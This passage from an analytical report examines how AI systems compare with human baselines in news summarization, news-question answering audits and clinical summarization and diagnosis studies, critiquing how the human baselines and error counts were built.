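| CNN/Daily Mail highlights | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |
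| Instruct Davinci, CNN/Daily Mail | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSum opening sentences | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Davinci, XSum | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Freelance writers, both collections | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci, both collections | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the original summaries do not represent human performance at all. The first four rows alone would suggest that the model summarized news far better than people, but most of the other systems beat the original summaries too. Giving Instruct Davinci five XSum summaries as examples to follow even lowered its faithfulness on that collection from 97% to 77%.

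For a better baseline, Zhang and colleagues hired six freelance writers through Upwork. All had experience writing blog posts, product descriptions or website introductions, and had passed a trial in which they summarized five articles. They had to summarize each article in around 50 words, as if for a newsletter. They earned $4 per article, or $16 to $20 an hour, since each article took about 12 to 15 minutes. Three of them summarized each of 100 articles, half from each collection.

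The freelancers' summaries were much better than the originals, and the model's lead in faithfulness shrank to 5 points, from 15 on CNN/Daily Mail and 60 on XSum. Better writing explains only part of this change. The freelancers received the full BBC articles, including the opening sentence, so a name or date they took from that sentence did not look invented. This made the comparison fairer than the one with the original journalists, who were judged on a task nobody had set them.

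The result is a baseline for competent, decently paid copywriters who spend about 15 minutes on an article. It is weak evidence of how a news agency's editors would perform, since they have more practice and may already know the story.

### What the raters disagreed about

The ratings in the table do not control for length, and longer summaries can look better because they contain more. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second, blinded comparison between summaries of similar length. Instruct Davinci kept exceeding its word limit, so they asked it for 25 words and got summaries averaging 52.0, close to the freelancers' average of 53.2. Raters recruited through Upwork compared 100 pairs and could call the two summaries equally good.

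Overall, the raters liked the freelancers' and the model's summaries equally, which is the basis for the claim that the model had reached parity with human writers. But the raters hardly agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, was 0.07. Some raters consistently preferred the freelancers' summaries and others the model's, so the even split is an average of opposing preferences, and a different small group of raters could easily have favored either side. One rater, who had also written summaries for the study, preferred the model's 57% of the time even though its style was quite unlike their own.

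The raters agreed more, though still only modestly (0.32), on which summary contained more facts. They chose the freelancer's in 51.1% of cases, so there was no real difference.

The model and the freelancers wrote in very different styles. In the model's summaries, 92% of the words also appeared in the article, compared with 81% in the freelancers'. The passages the model copied averaged about 12 words, and the freelancers' averaged about 2. In ten pairs that Zhang and colleagues analysed by hand, the freelancers never copied a whole sentence, while the model sometimes did. The freelancers more often rephrased the article or replaced a detail with something more general, though nobody had told them to.

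This matters for the faithfulness scores because copying avoids the mistakes that rewording can introduce. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article always supports its own first sentence, so a system could do well on an automatic check of faithfulness by repeating that sentence every time. The model's 98% against the freelancers' 93% may be partly due to copying, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. How the model achieves its accuracy makes no difference to a reader who only wants to avoid being misinformed, but the score is weaker evidence that the model would stay accurate when it has to combine or explain the source material.

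### A stronger claim and later evidence against it

Later in 2023, *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, by Pu, Gao and Wan, made the much stronger claim that most conventional research on summarization was no longer necessary. They compared summaries by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human summaries on five tasks, and raters preferred the models' summaries on all of them.

They used articles published after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized the answers. But they used the old methods to build their new datasets. For single news articles, they again repurposed human summaries from websites such as the *Daily Mail*'s. For a task that required a Chinese summary of an English article, the "human" summary was the English one, translated by Google Translate and corrected by a graduate student in linguistics.

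Two graduate students rated each task's 50 items for $10 an hour. In a further check on GPT-4, annotators counted the sentences that contained hallucinations. In summaries of single news articles, they found 8 in GPT-4's and 13 in the human ones. In summaries of several articles, they found 5 in GPT-4's and 62 in the human ones.

Pu and colleagues suspected that added information was the main cause of the human errors, and their breakdown supports this for single articles. About 8 of the 13 human hallucinations were additions and 5 were misrepresentations, while GPT-4 had about 4 of each. The explanation is less complete for summaries of several articles, where about 45 of the 62 human hallucinations were additions, leaving 17 misrepresentations compared with GPT-4's 3. The human summaries may also have been longer, but the counts can't be converted into error rates because Pu and colleagues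 don't give the total number of sentences.

Newer evidence favours the human writers. The 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues includes DiverseSumm, a dataset in which each summary covers several news articles about one event. When automatic methods checked the summaries' claims against those articles alone, the human summaries scored 0.816 on average, and the five models scored between 0.737 and 0.763. Pu and colleagues had found 62 hallucinations by humans and 5 by GPT-4 on the same kind of task. Models are unlikely to have become worse at it since 2023, so the reversal probably comes from different human summaries and different ways of counting errors.

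Liu and colleagues also commissioned new summaries. They recruited 81 crowd workers, gave them the same instructions as the models and allowed them up to 120 minutes per item. The workers could consult outside sources but not AI tools. On the 24 news items, their summaries scored 0.38 points higher for faithfulness than the average model's on a five-point scale, while the summaries that came with the collection scored 0.32 points higher. The 2023 freelancers had spent about 15 minutes on each article and did about as well as a much weaker model. Extra time could explain some of the difference, but nobody has tested the same writers with both time limits.

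The raters also differed. Liu and colleagues tested 787 candidates and kept the 167 whose scores tracked those of an expert with a doctorate in the relevant field (journalism and media studies for news). These raters agreed well (0.70 to 0.78 on the news items), partly because only people who judged as the expert did were admitted. Selecting raters this way is sensible for faithfulness, where there is usually a right answer. For overall preference, the low agreement in the 2023 study may be closer to how readers differ.

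### An audit without human answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used no human baseline in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", were based on real searches by the public. The organizers chose them from a longer list, picking the ones that the most broadcasters had covered, without regard to difficulty. Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

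This produced 2,709 answers in 14 languages in May and June 2025, not counting refusals. The answers covered only 30 questions, so a few easy or hard ones could noticeably change the result. Excluding problems with sources, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

The broadcasters' journalists, 271 in all, rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They did know that they were judging AI. They looked for five kinds of problem:

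- inaccurate facts or quotations
- claims that the cited sources did not support, or answers without sources
- opinions presented as facts
- a slant that the assistant added to the broadcaster's reporting
- missing context

They rated each as "no issues", "some issues" or "significant issues". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Project teams then reviewed every "significant issues" rating.

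Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Counting minor issues as well raises the rate to 81%, and counting only significant inaccuracies lowers it to 20%. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers. That category can include a true statement with no link, which is only harder to check. Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, and no other assistant exceeded 24%. Without Gemini, the overall rate would be about 34%.

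Some of the errors were serious by any standard. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in the same answer that gave the date he died. Perplexity made up quotations from a trade union and the city council when asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Other complaints were more minor, such as the Spanish broadcaster RTVE's objection that ChatGPT said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience" when the source had suggested a lack of "preparation".

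The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but does not seem to have published a new round. When the EBU called for stricter rules on AI in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the previous year's rates. Those rates describe free assistants from mid-2025, which ran on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

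### Error rates in newspapers

No journalist answered the same 30 questions, so one possible substitute is a human error rate from research on newspapers. Scott Maier of the University of Oregon ran the largest study of this kind in 2005. He collected 4,800 stories from 14 US newspapers and asked the people and institutions cited as primary sources to judge their accuracy, according to EJO's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006).

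These sources found at least one factual error in nearly half of the stories, according to Porlezza and Russ-Mohl's review of this research. Adding "subjective" errors, which are open to interpretation, brought the rate to 61%. EJO wrongly reported that 61% of the stories contained factual inaccuracies.

Maier also studied how often newspapers correct their mistakes, this time counting only errors that should be hard to dispute, such as wrong names and addresses. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) explains that he collected all the stories from a newspaper before sending out any questionnaires, to keep reporters from becoming more careful. According to the online magazine Slate, about 69% of the sources for 3,600 stories replied, and they reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories. That is again about half of the stories with a reply, and roughly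 two errors in each faulty one.

In *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl repeated the method with regional newspapers and found factual errors in 60% of Swiss stories and 52% of Italian ones, compared with 48% in the United States. These figures cast some doubt on Maynez and colleagues' presumption that the BBC's opening sentences were all true, although regional newspapers may make more mistakes than the BBC.

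Compared with these newspaper rates, the EBU and BBC figures can make AI assistants look equally reliable, better or worse, depending on which numbers are used. The two most quoted figures, 48% for newspapers and 45% for assistants, are about equal. Assistants look more than twice as accurate if their 20% rate for significant inaccuracies is compared with the newspapers' 48%. They look worse, by 81% to 61%, if minor issues and subjective errors are counted.

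None of these subtractions is valid, partly because the studies counted errors differently. A newspaper story counted as faulty even if its only error was a misspelled name. A journalist rating an AI answer could call the same mistake minor, which would keep the answer out of the 45%. But an AI answer could fail for not linking to a source, which nobody would count as a fault in a printed newspaper.

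Length matters too. If each statement in a text has a probability *q* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a text with *n* statements has at least one error is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Suppose a newspaper and a chatbot both get 2% of their statements wrong. A chatbot's answer with 10 statements then has an 18% chance of containing an error, and a newspaper's story with 30 statements has a 45% chance. The story looks two and a half times as bad, although both sources have the same error rate per statement.

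The two studies also differed in who did the checking. The people who judged the newspaper stories had first-hand knowledge of the events, so they could spot a wrong age or a misreported remark that no outsider would notice. Maier assumed that they were right, though some may have called a story inaccurate because it made them look bad. Nearly a third of those asked never replied, and people with a complaint may have been keener to answer than those without one. The journalists in the AI study had to rely largely on published information, much of it from their own employers, so that study partly used the press, which Maier was testing, as its standard of accuracy. If a broadcaster had misreported someone's age and ChatGPT repeated it, the answer would probably have passed.

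The items also differed. Maier's newspapers reported mainly on local events, which reporters often have to reconstruct from scratch. The assistants answered questions about major stories that thousands of journalists had already covered. This should have made the assistants' task easier.

### Findings that need no human baseline

An audit like the EBU and BBC's can still compare assistants with one another, because they all faced the same questions and raters. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems was 72%, against 15% for Copilot and Perplexity. Users can use a difference that large to decide which product to avoid, at least as of mid-2025, and Google can use it to decide what to fix.

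Repeating an audit can show whether a product is improving, provided the method stays the same. In the BBC's first round, in December 2024, 51% of answers had significant issues. In its part of the 2025 study the rate was 37%, and the rate for accuracy alone fell from 31% to 25%. This is encouraging, but the method changed. The later questions had to be chosen further in advance, so they probably included fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants. The BBC also tested paid versions of some assistants in the first round but only free versions in the second, which could have hidden some progress. The samples were also small, with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second.

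For some errors, the absolute rate matters regardless of how often people make them. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the accuracy of those quotations. A publisher deciding whether to let an assistant quote its reporters unsupervised can decide that rate is too high without knowing how often journalists misquote people. The examples are also useful without a human comparison, because they show editors which mistakes to look for.

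The EBU and BBC went further and concluded that AI assistants are "not a reliable way to access and consume news". This is fair by the standards public broadcasters set for themselves. But it does not show whether people would be better informed if they stopped using an assistant, because that depends on what they would do instead. The broadcasters also have an interest in the answer, since they worry that assistants are drawing audiences away from their websites.

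For many people the alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, and a test can include one without hiring human writers. In August 2026, Abu-Fadel reported on such a comparison in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The American broadcaster NPR, which had taken part in the EBU study, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge the false claims.

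These were trap questions with false premises, unlike those of the EBU and BBC, so the result cannot be used to correct the 45%. A test of whether a false premise gets challenged may also favour chatbots, which reply in sentences, over search engines, which mostly return links. Even so, the result is more directly relevant to a reader deciding whether to type a question into a chatbot or a search engine.

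## Summaries of patient records: notes written in practice as the human standard

The opening sentences of BBC articles made a poor human baseline because the journalists were not writing summaries. Doctors routinely summarize patient records, so researchers can take a human baseline for medical texts from hospital files. But doctors write these summaries in whatever time they have, for colleagues who will see the same patient, and they know things about the patient that no single document contains.

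The best-known comparison with such notes comes from Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023), in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2024. They used four types of text:

- **Radiology reports.** A radiologist describes a scan under "findings" and then draws the main conclusions under "impression". The models had to write the impression from the findings. The human version was the impression that a hospital doctor had written during routine care.
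- **Patient questions.** Patients had sent long messages to the US National Library of Medicine. Three medical experts had reduced each message to one short question that would still retrieve a complete answer. They did this for a research dataset, so these summaries are not notes from practice.
- **Progress notes.** The models had to turn a daily note about an intensive care patient into a ranked list of three to seven problems. The human lists came from intensive care doctors at one American hospital.
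- **Conversations.** The models had to write an assessment and a treatment plan from the transcript of an appointment. Here the "human" version was itself partly artificial, because a language model had drafted it before medical scribes and doctors corrected it.

"Adapted" refers to two ways of preparing a general model for these tasks. In one, software found the texts in the same collection that were most similar to each new text and put them in the prompt with experts' summaries of them. The other was to retrain a small part of the model on such pairs of texts and summaries. Van Veen and colleagues tried eight models and chose GPT-4, with as many examples as would fit in its prompt, because it scored best on automatic measures. These measures are mostly based on resemblance to the experts' summaries.

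The model had a stated task, relevant examples, and a length limit for two of the three types of text that doctors later judged. Many of the radiologists wrote their impressions between 2001 and 2016, without knowing that anyone would grade them.

### What the ten doctors preferred

Five radiologists judged the summaries of radiology reports, and five hospitalists (doctors who specialize in inpatient care) judged the summaries of patient questions and progress notes. Van Veen and colleagues left out the conversations because they were too long to read in bulk. Each doctor saw 100 pairs of summaries per type of text, without knowing which summary was the model's. For each pair, they said which summary captured the important information more completely, which had less false information, and which had less unimportant information.

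Across all these judgements, the doctors preferred the model's summary in 36% of cases and the expert's in 19%, and rated the two as equal in 45%. One can report this as the model doing at least as well as the expert 81% of the time, or as the expert doing at least as well as the model 64% of the time. Stanford's own news item, *AI can Outperform Humans in Writing Medical Summaries* (Stanford HAI, 2024), wrongly says that physicians preferred the AI summaries "more often than not", since 36% is not a majority.

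The average scores show where the model's lead came from. The scale runs from −10 (a strong preference for the expert) to +10 (a strong preference for the model).

| Type of text | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Patient questions | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Progress notes | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The model's lead was mostly in completeness. It was only slightly ahead on correctness, which is closest to what this report calls epistemic failure, and on progress notes that lead was small enough to be due to chance. It did best on radiology reports. *Clinical Text Summarization* (2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that the radiologists never judged the human impression more correct in 500 comparisons.

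Van Veen and colleagues also counted fabricated information. The model misinterpreted something ambiguous in 6% of its summaries, compared with 9% for the experts. It got a fact wrong in 2%, compared with 4% for the experts. The gap was widest for hallucinations, which appeared in 5% of the model's summaries and 12% of the experts'.

### Knowledge that is missing from the supplied text

This count, like the one for the BBC's sentences, treats anything that cannot be inferred from the supplied text as a hallucination, even if it is true. A doctor who has examined the patient, read last week's scan or spoken to the surgeon may well add such details, and here nobody can look them up to check whether they are true.

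Van Veen and colleagues noticed one form of this problem. Radiologists often write that something has "not significantly changed from prior", referring to an earlier scan that the model never saw. The researchers told the raters to disregard such phrases, along with recommendations for further tests. This helps when the wording makes the use of outside knowledge obvious, but often it doesn't. One expert's problem list included a urinary tract infection that the progress note did not support. The rater took it for a hallucination by the model, and Van Veen and colleagues use the case to show that experts hallucinate too. This expert may have done so, but could also have learned of the infection from a lab result elsewhere in the patient's file, and there is no way to tell which from the supplied note.

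Outside knowledge does not excuse every human error. In one radiology report, the expert confused left and right, so the impression contradicted the findings. At least one of them had to be wrong, and a surgeon could act on either. Van Veen and colleagues describe such mistakes as common among the experts, and the model avoided them.

The completeness scores are harder to interpret, because what a summary should leave out depends on who will read it. In one progress note, the model listed low blood pressure and anaemia, which the expert had omitted. The expert may have forgotten them, or may have thought them too minor to mention to colleagues who were already treating the patient. The people who wrote the short patient questions left out everything that wasn't needed to search for an answer. A rater asked which version captures more of the important information may penalize them for these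 deliberate omissions.

In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a summary needs a defined purpose and audience before it can be judged. They say the design of Van Veen's study casts doubt on its claim that language models can outperform experts. They also suspect that researchers choose tasks for which data is available. Of the 30 studies, 17 summarized radiology reports and 15 used the same public collection of intensive care records from one hospital. Van Veen's study was, however, the only one of the 30 to analyse risks to patients.

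In *Large language models for reducing clinicians' documentation burden*, a commentary published with the study in *Nature Medicine*, Roberts is more impressed by the result but doubts that the radiology task matters much in practice. Once a radiologist has read the scan and written down the findings, writing the impression takes little extra work. Roberts also notes that the raters were not treating these patients, and asks for trials in which doctors use the summaries for their own patients.

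### Time pressure

Lack of time also lowers the quality of routine notes, but it is a different kind of handicap. A discharge summary, which tells a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital, can take 15 to 30 minutes to write, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*. In one earlier survey, 44% of hospitalists said they were too busy to write good discharge summaries.

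Hurried notes are the right baseline for a hospital that is thinking of replacing them, but not for the claim in Van Veen's title, which is about what medical experts can do. The missing context distorts both comparisons. A true statement from a doctor's own knowledge is useful to the next doctor, so it should not count as an error in either comparison.

### Discharge summaries: equal quality, different errors

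In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), published in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco gave GPT-4 Turbo much longer records to summarize. They picked 100 hospital stays of three to six days at random and had the model write the narrative part of each discharge summary from the notes made during the stay. Those notes could total 31,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), about thirty times the length of an average progress note in Van Veen's study. The human version was the narrative a doctor had written at the time.

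Fourteen hospitalists, with two reviewing each stay, compared both versions with the full notes and scored the potential harm of every error from 0 to 7. Three primary care doctors and five doctors from nursing facilities, who regularly receive such summaries, joined them in rating overall quality. Nobody told the raters which version was the model's, but some may have guessed because the doctors' narratives had more abbreviations and more blanked-out names.

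| Average score or count | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Conciseness (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Omissions per summary | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies per summary | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations per summary | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Potential harm per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm per summary (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

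The small difference in overall quality could easily be chance, and the raters had no clear preference for either version. Yet the model made 2.91 errors per summary and the doctors 1.82. The three scores below overall quality in the table suggest how both can be true. The model's summaries were shorter and read better, while the doctors' were more complete. A rater who gave the three qualities equal weight would score the model at

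(4.01 + 4.16 + 3.72) / 3 ≈ 3.96

and the doctors at

(3.70 + 4.01 + 4.13) / 3 ≈ 3.95.

If a summary gets only an overall score, good prose can make up for a missing diagnosis. A doctor who has to decide on the patient's next treatment may not find that acceptable.

The model's errors were, on average, no more dangerous than the doctors', but it made more of them, so its summaries had more than twice the potential for harm. The average harm score per summary was still below 1, the level for mild distress or inconvenience, for both the model and the doctors. Eleven errors, six by the model and five by the doctors, scored at least 4 ("potential for permanent harm"), and ten of those were omissions. The model's main weakness here was that it omitted twice as much as the doctors did, although discussions of AI in medicine mostly focus on hallucinations.

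The doctors also hallucinated about as often as the model. The researchers suggest that some of the doctors' apparent hallucinations may be facts they learned on the last day and had not yet put in the notes, though the researchers don't rule out ordinary mistakes.

The model was more complete than the experts in Van Veen's study and less complete than the doctors in this one. The length of the source is a likely reason. A model that pays equal attention to every line can easily include everything important when it summarizes a 75-word list of findings. Choosing what matters from several days of notes is harder, and a doctor who treated the patient has an advantage. Van Veen's study also gave GPT-4 examples of expert summaries to imitate. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

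A larger study at a Dutch academic hospital, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found much the same pattern in April 2025. Eight blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs. The model's summaries were less complete, more concise and about as correct, and both versions had a median total of 14 points out of 15. Despite the equal median totals, 95.5% of the physicians' summaries were trusted by both of their reviewers, compared with only 85.3% of the model's.

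Doctors did even better on handoff notes, which they write when an emergency patient moves to another team. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, the doctors' notes scored higher than the model's on all six measures, including correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

### Summaries that clinicians wrote for the test

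A few researchers have asked clinicians to write summaries specifically for a study. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, had seven British general practitioners (GPs) invent 70 patient records, each covering ten visits. A different GP then summarized each record, and so did GPT-4. Both had the same instructions, to write about 100 words for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. The GPs were not doing this between appointments, and they took a median of seven minutes just to read a record, most of a standard ten-minute appointment.

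Under these conditions the GPs scored slightly higher than GPT-4, averaging 7.39 out of 10 against 7.00, the reverse of Van Veen's ranking. Raters agreed that 92% of the GPs' summaries contained nothing superfluous, compared with only 41% of GPT-4's. But GPT-4 was less likely to leave out something important, and the raters were more willing to use its summaries without edits. They found inaccuracies 12 times in the GPs' summaries and 11 times in GPT-4's.

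Using invented patients also removes the problem of outside knowledge, because a GP can know nothing about them beyond the record. The raters labelled one statement by GPT-4 as a hallucination and none by the GPs. This is what one would expect if many of the doctors' hallucinations in the other studies were true facts from memory. It doesn't show that all of them were, because these raters counted hallucinations differently and the records were much simpler than a hospital file.

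The GPs' small lead is also weak evidence because the blinding largely failed. The raters correctly identified a summary's author 90% of the time. They were the same seven GPs who wrote the records and the human summaries, and all seven co-authored the study. A slight preference for their colleagues' style, or for doctors over machines, could explain the 0.39-point gap.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Nine eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters from scratch for six simulated patients, while eight others edited a model's drafts. Editing saved about a minute per discharge summary, but the uncertainty ranged from two and a half minutes saved to half a minute lost. Referral letters took longer with a draft. If checking a draft takes as long as writing the note, a hospital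 gains little from a model that merely matches its doctors.

In the one direct comparison with GPT-4, where clinicians had time and a clear brief, the overall ranking changed, though by a small margin. The extra time may not be the cause, because the patients, the type of summary and the raters were also different. No study seems to have compared notes that the same doctors wrote from the same records on a working day and at leisure. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are also several generations old, and newer models may omit less.

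Routine notes that doctors wrote without AI are becoming harder to collect as well. The San Francisco summaries date from 2019 to 2022, before hospitals had AI drafting tools. Healthcare Purchasing News reported that in August 2025 Stanford began sending the 11 doctors on one unit an AI-written draft for each of their patients every morning. A researcher who uses that unit's later discharge summaries as the human baseline will partly be comparing one model with another.

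## Diagnosis of published hard cases: doctors with and without reference tools

Doctors who summarized real hospital records had an advantage over the models because they knew the patients. A diagnostic test built from published cases removes this advantage, since no one taking it has met the patients. But doctors at work also look things up and ask colleagues, and a test can prevent them from doing either.

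In June 2025, Microsoft announced the results of its best-known medical comparison. Its system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of very hard cases. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reports that this was more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the comparison in detail.

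### How Microsoft's test worked

The cases come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes regularly. At each conference, an expert hears a real patient's history and first test results, reasons through the possible diseases, and commits to a diagnosis. Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025 and turned each into an exercise with four steps:

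1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences about the patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils that antibiotics had not helped.
2. They ask questions and order tests. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only when someone asks for it. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work".
3. Each test adds its price from an American health system's list, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit.
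4. They give one final diagnosis. Another language model, the judge, compares it with the published one and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, which means that the main disease is right and the treatment would hardly change.

If someone ordered a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper made up a result consistent with the case. In early trials it had replied "not available", which showed people that they were on the wrong track.

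Using language models to run and mark the test is risky, so Nori and colleagues had physicians check both. The physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, none of which revealed the diagnosis. Microsoft's own doctors also regraded 112 final diagnoses, half from the AI system and half from people. They disagreed with the judge on five, and in four the judge had been too strict.

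Microsoft's MAI-DxO instructs one language model to play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks the others' work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered $3,431 of care, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

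The table shows the main results. All the MAI-DxO versions used o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 85.5% score comes from a version of the system that pools the work of several simulated panels, while 19.9% is the average for doctors working alone. The panels account for little of the gap, because o3 scored 78.6% without one.

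The physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. On average, they each completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes, asked 6.6 questions and ordered 7.2 tests per case. The best of them got 41% right. Nori and colleagues set no time limit but asked the physicians to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

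The two headline percentages also come from different sets of cases, because the AI systems attempted all 304 while the physicians saw only the newest 56. This difference doesn't seem to have favoured the AI. When Nori and colleagues separately ran MAI-DxO on just those 56 cases, it scored 83.9%, about four times the physicians' rate.

### What the physicians could not use

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. In *AI vs doctors*, a *BMJ* blog post, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) object that the physicians also lacked textbooks and colleagues, and that the striking results come from artificial conditions. The trade magazine *Medical Economics* presents the same restrictions as a way to ensure a direct comparison.

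The comparison is direct in that neither the doctors nor the model could look anything up. But a test without reference tools partly measures memory, where a model's advantage is greatest. A language model has absorbed a huge amount of medical writing during training, while doctors have little reason to memorize facts about rare diseases that they can find in a minute.

Nori and colleagues had two reasons for banning reference tools. The original cases are online, so a physician who searched for the symptoms might have found the published answer. Search engines also display AI-written summaries, so the physicians' scores would partly have reflected the AI's performance. Both concerns are sensible, but they don't justify banning textbooks, which would rarely contain the answer to a case from the previous year. Researchers could also let physicians search, record which pages they open, and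 discard any case in which someone found the original report.

The models may also have seen some answers to the older cases in their training data. Nori and colleagues kept the newest 56 cases separate partly for this reason. Most of these appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest.

Access to colleagues is harder to restore than access to books. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master such a wide range of cases. In their example, a family doctor who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist, who then orders the advanced tests. The 17 primary care physicians in the test had to do both jobs. Nori and colleagues leave open whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams.

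For most patients with these diseases, then, the 19.9% doesn't measure the accuracy of the people who would otherwise make the diagnosis, or what the best specialists can do. It is most relevant to a clinic with no specialist within reach, a setting Nori and colleagues mention. Even such a clinic might be unable to do the biopsies and scans that the test let everyone order.

A rough specialist baseline may already exist, because every published case includes the conference expert's diagnosis. Nori and colleagues did not score those diagnoses. The experts worked from a prepared case presentation, so their scores would measure how well specialists diagnose once the evidence has been gathered.

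### Cases published because they are hard

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* raises another objection under the heading "Finding zebras, not recognising horses?" Medical students learn to consider common diseases ("horses") before rare ones ("zebras"). The 304 cases include some common diseases, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, but also a newborn whose low blood sugar came from a hormone-producing tumour. Nori and colleagues point out that the journal selects cases for their difficulty and teaching value, so low human scores are unsurprising.

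Selecting cases that doctors find difficult can make a model look better than doctors when the two are equally accurate. Suppose a doctor and a model each misdiagnose 10 out of 100 patients, and never the same patient. If a journal publishes only the 10 cases the doctor got wrong, the doctor scores 0% on them and the model 100%. Actual journal selection is much less extreme, and doctors and models share some of their mistakes, but the comparison is still biased in the model's favor whenever editors choose cases because they are hard for people.

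All the patients in the test were also seriously ill. No one was healthy or had a complaint that would pass by itself, so, as Nori and colleagues say, they could not measure false alarms. These can matter more than the hit rate when a disease is rare. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 patients with a common symptom have a dangerous disease. A system finds 85% of them and also wrongly names the disease in 5% of everyone else. It then produces 85 correct alarms and

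99,900 × 0.05 = 4,995

false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are right. A test with only sick patients would give this system 85%, and would give the same score to one that never raised a false alarm. The physicians' false alarms are missing too. A family doctor who tends to expect a common illness will do badly on these cases and may be right about nearly everyone in the waiting room.

### What search and textbooks are worth

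Researchers at Google had already tested doctors with and without reference tools on the same series of cases (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*). Twenty American specialists in internal medicine, with a median of nine years' experience, worked on 302 cases published between 2013 and 2023. Two doctors read each case, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. Then one, chosen at random, revised the list with search engines and standard medical references, while the other could also use AMIE, a Google language model trained further on medical data.

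Nineteen doctors from the relevant specialties marked whether each list contained the correct diagnosis and, if so, its position in the list. They knew the correct diagnoses but not where the lists came from.

| | Correct diagnosis in first place | Correct diagnosis anywhere in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Doctors with search and references | 24.3% | 44.5% |
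| Doctors with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

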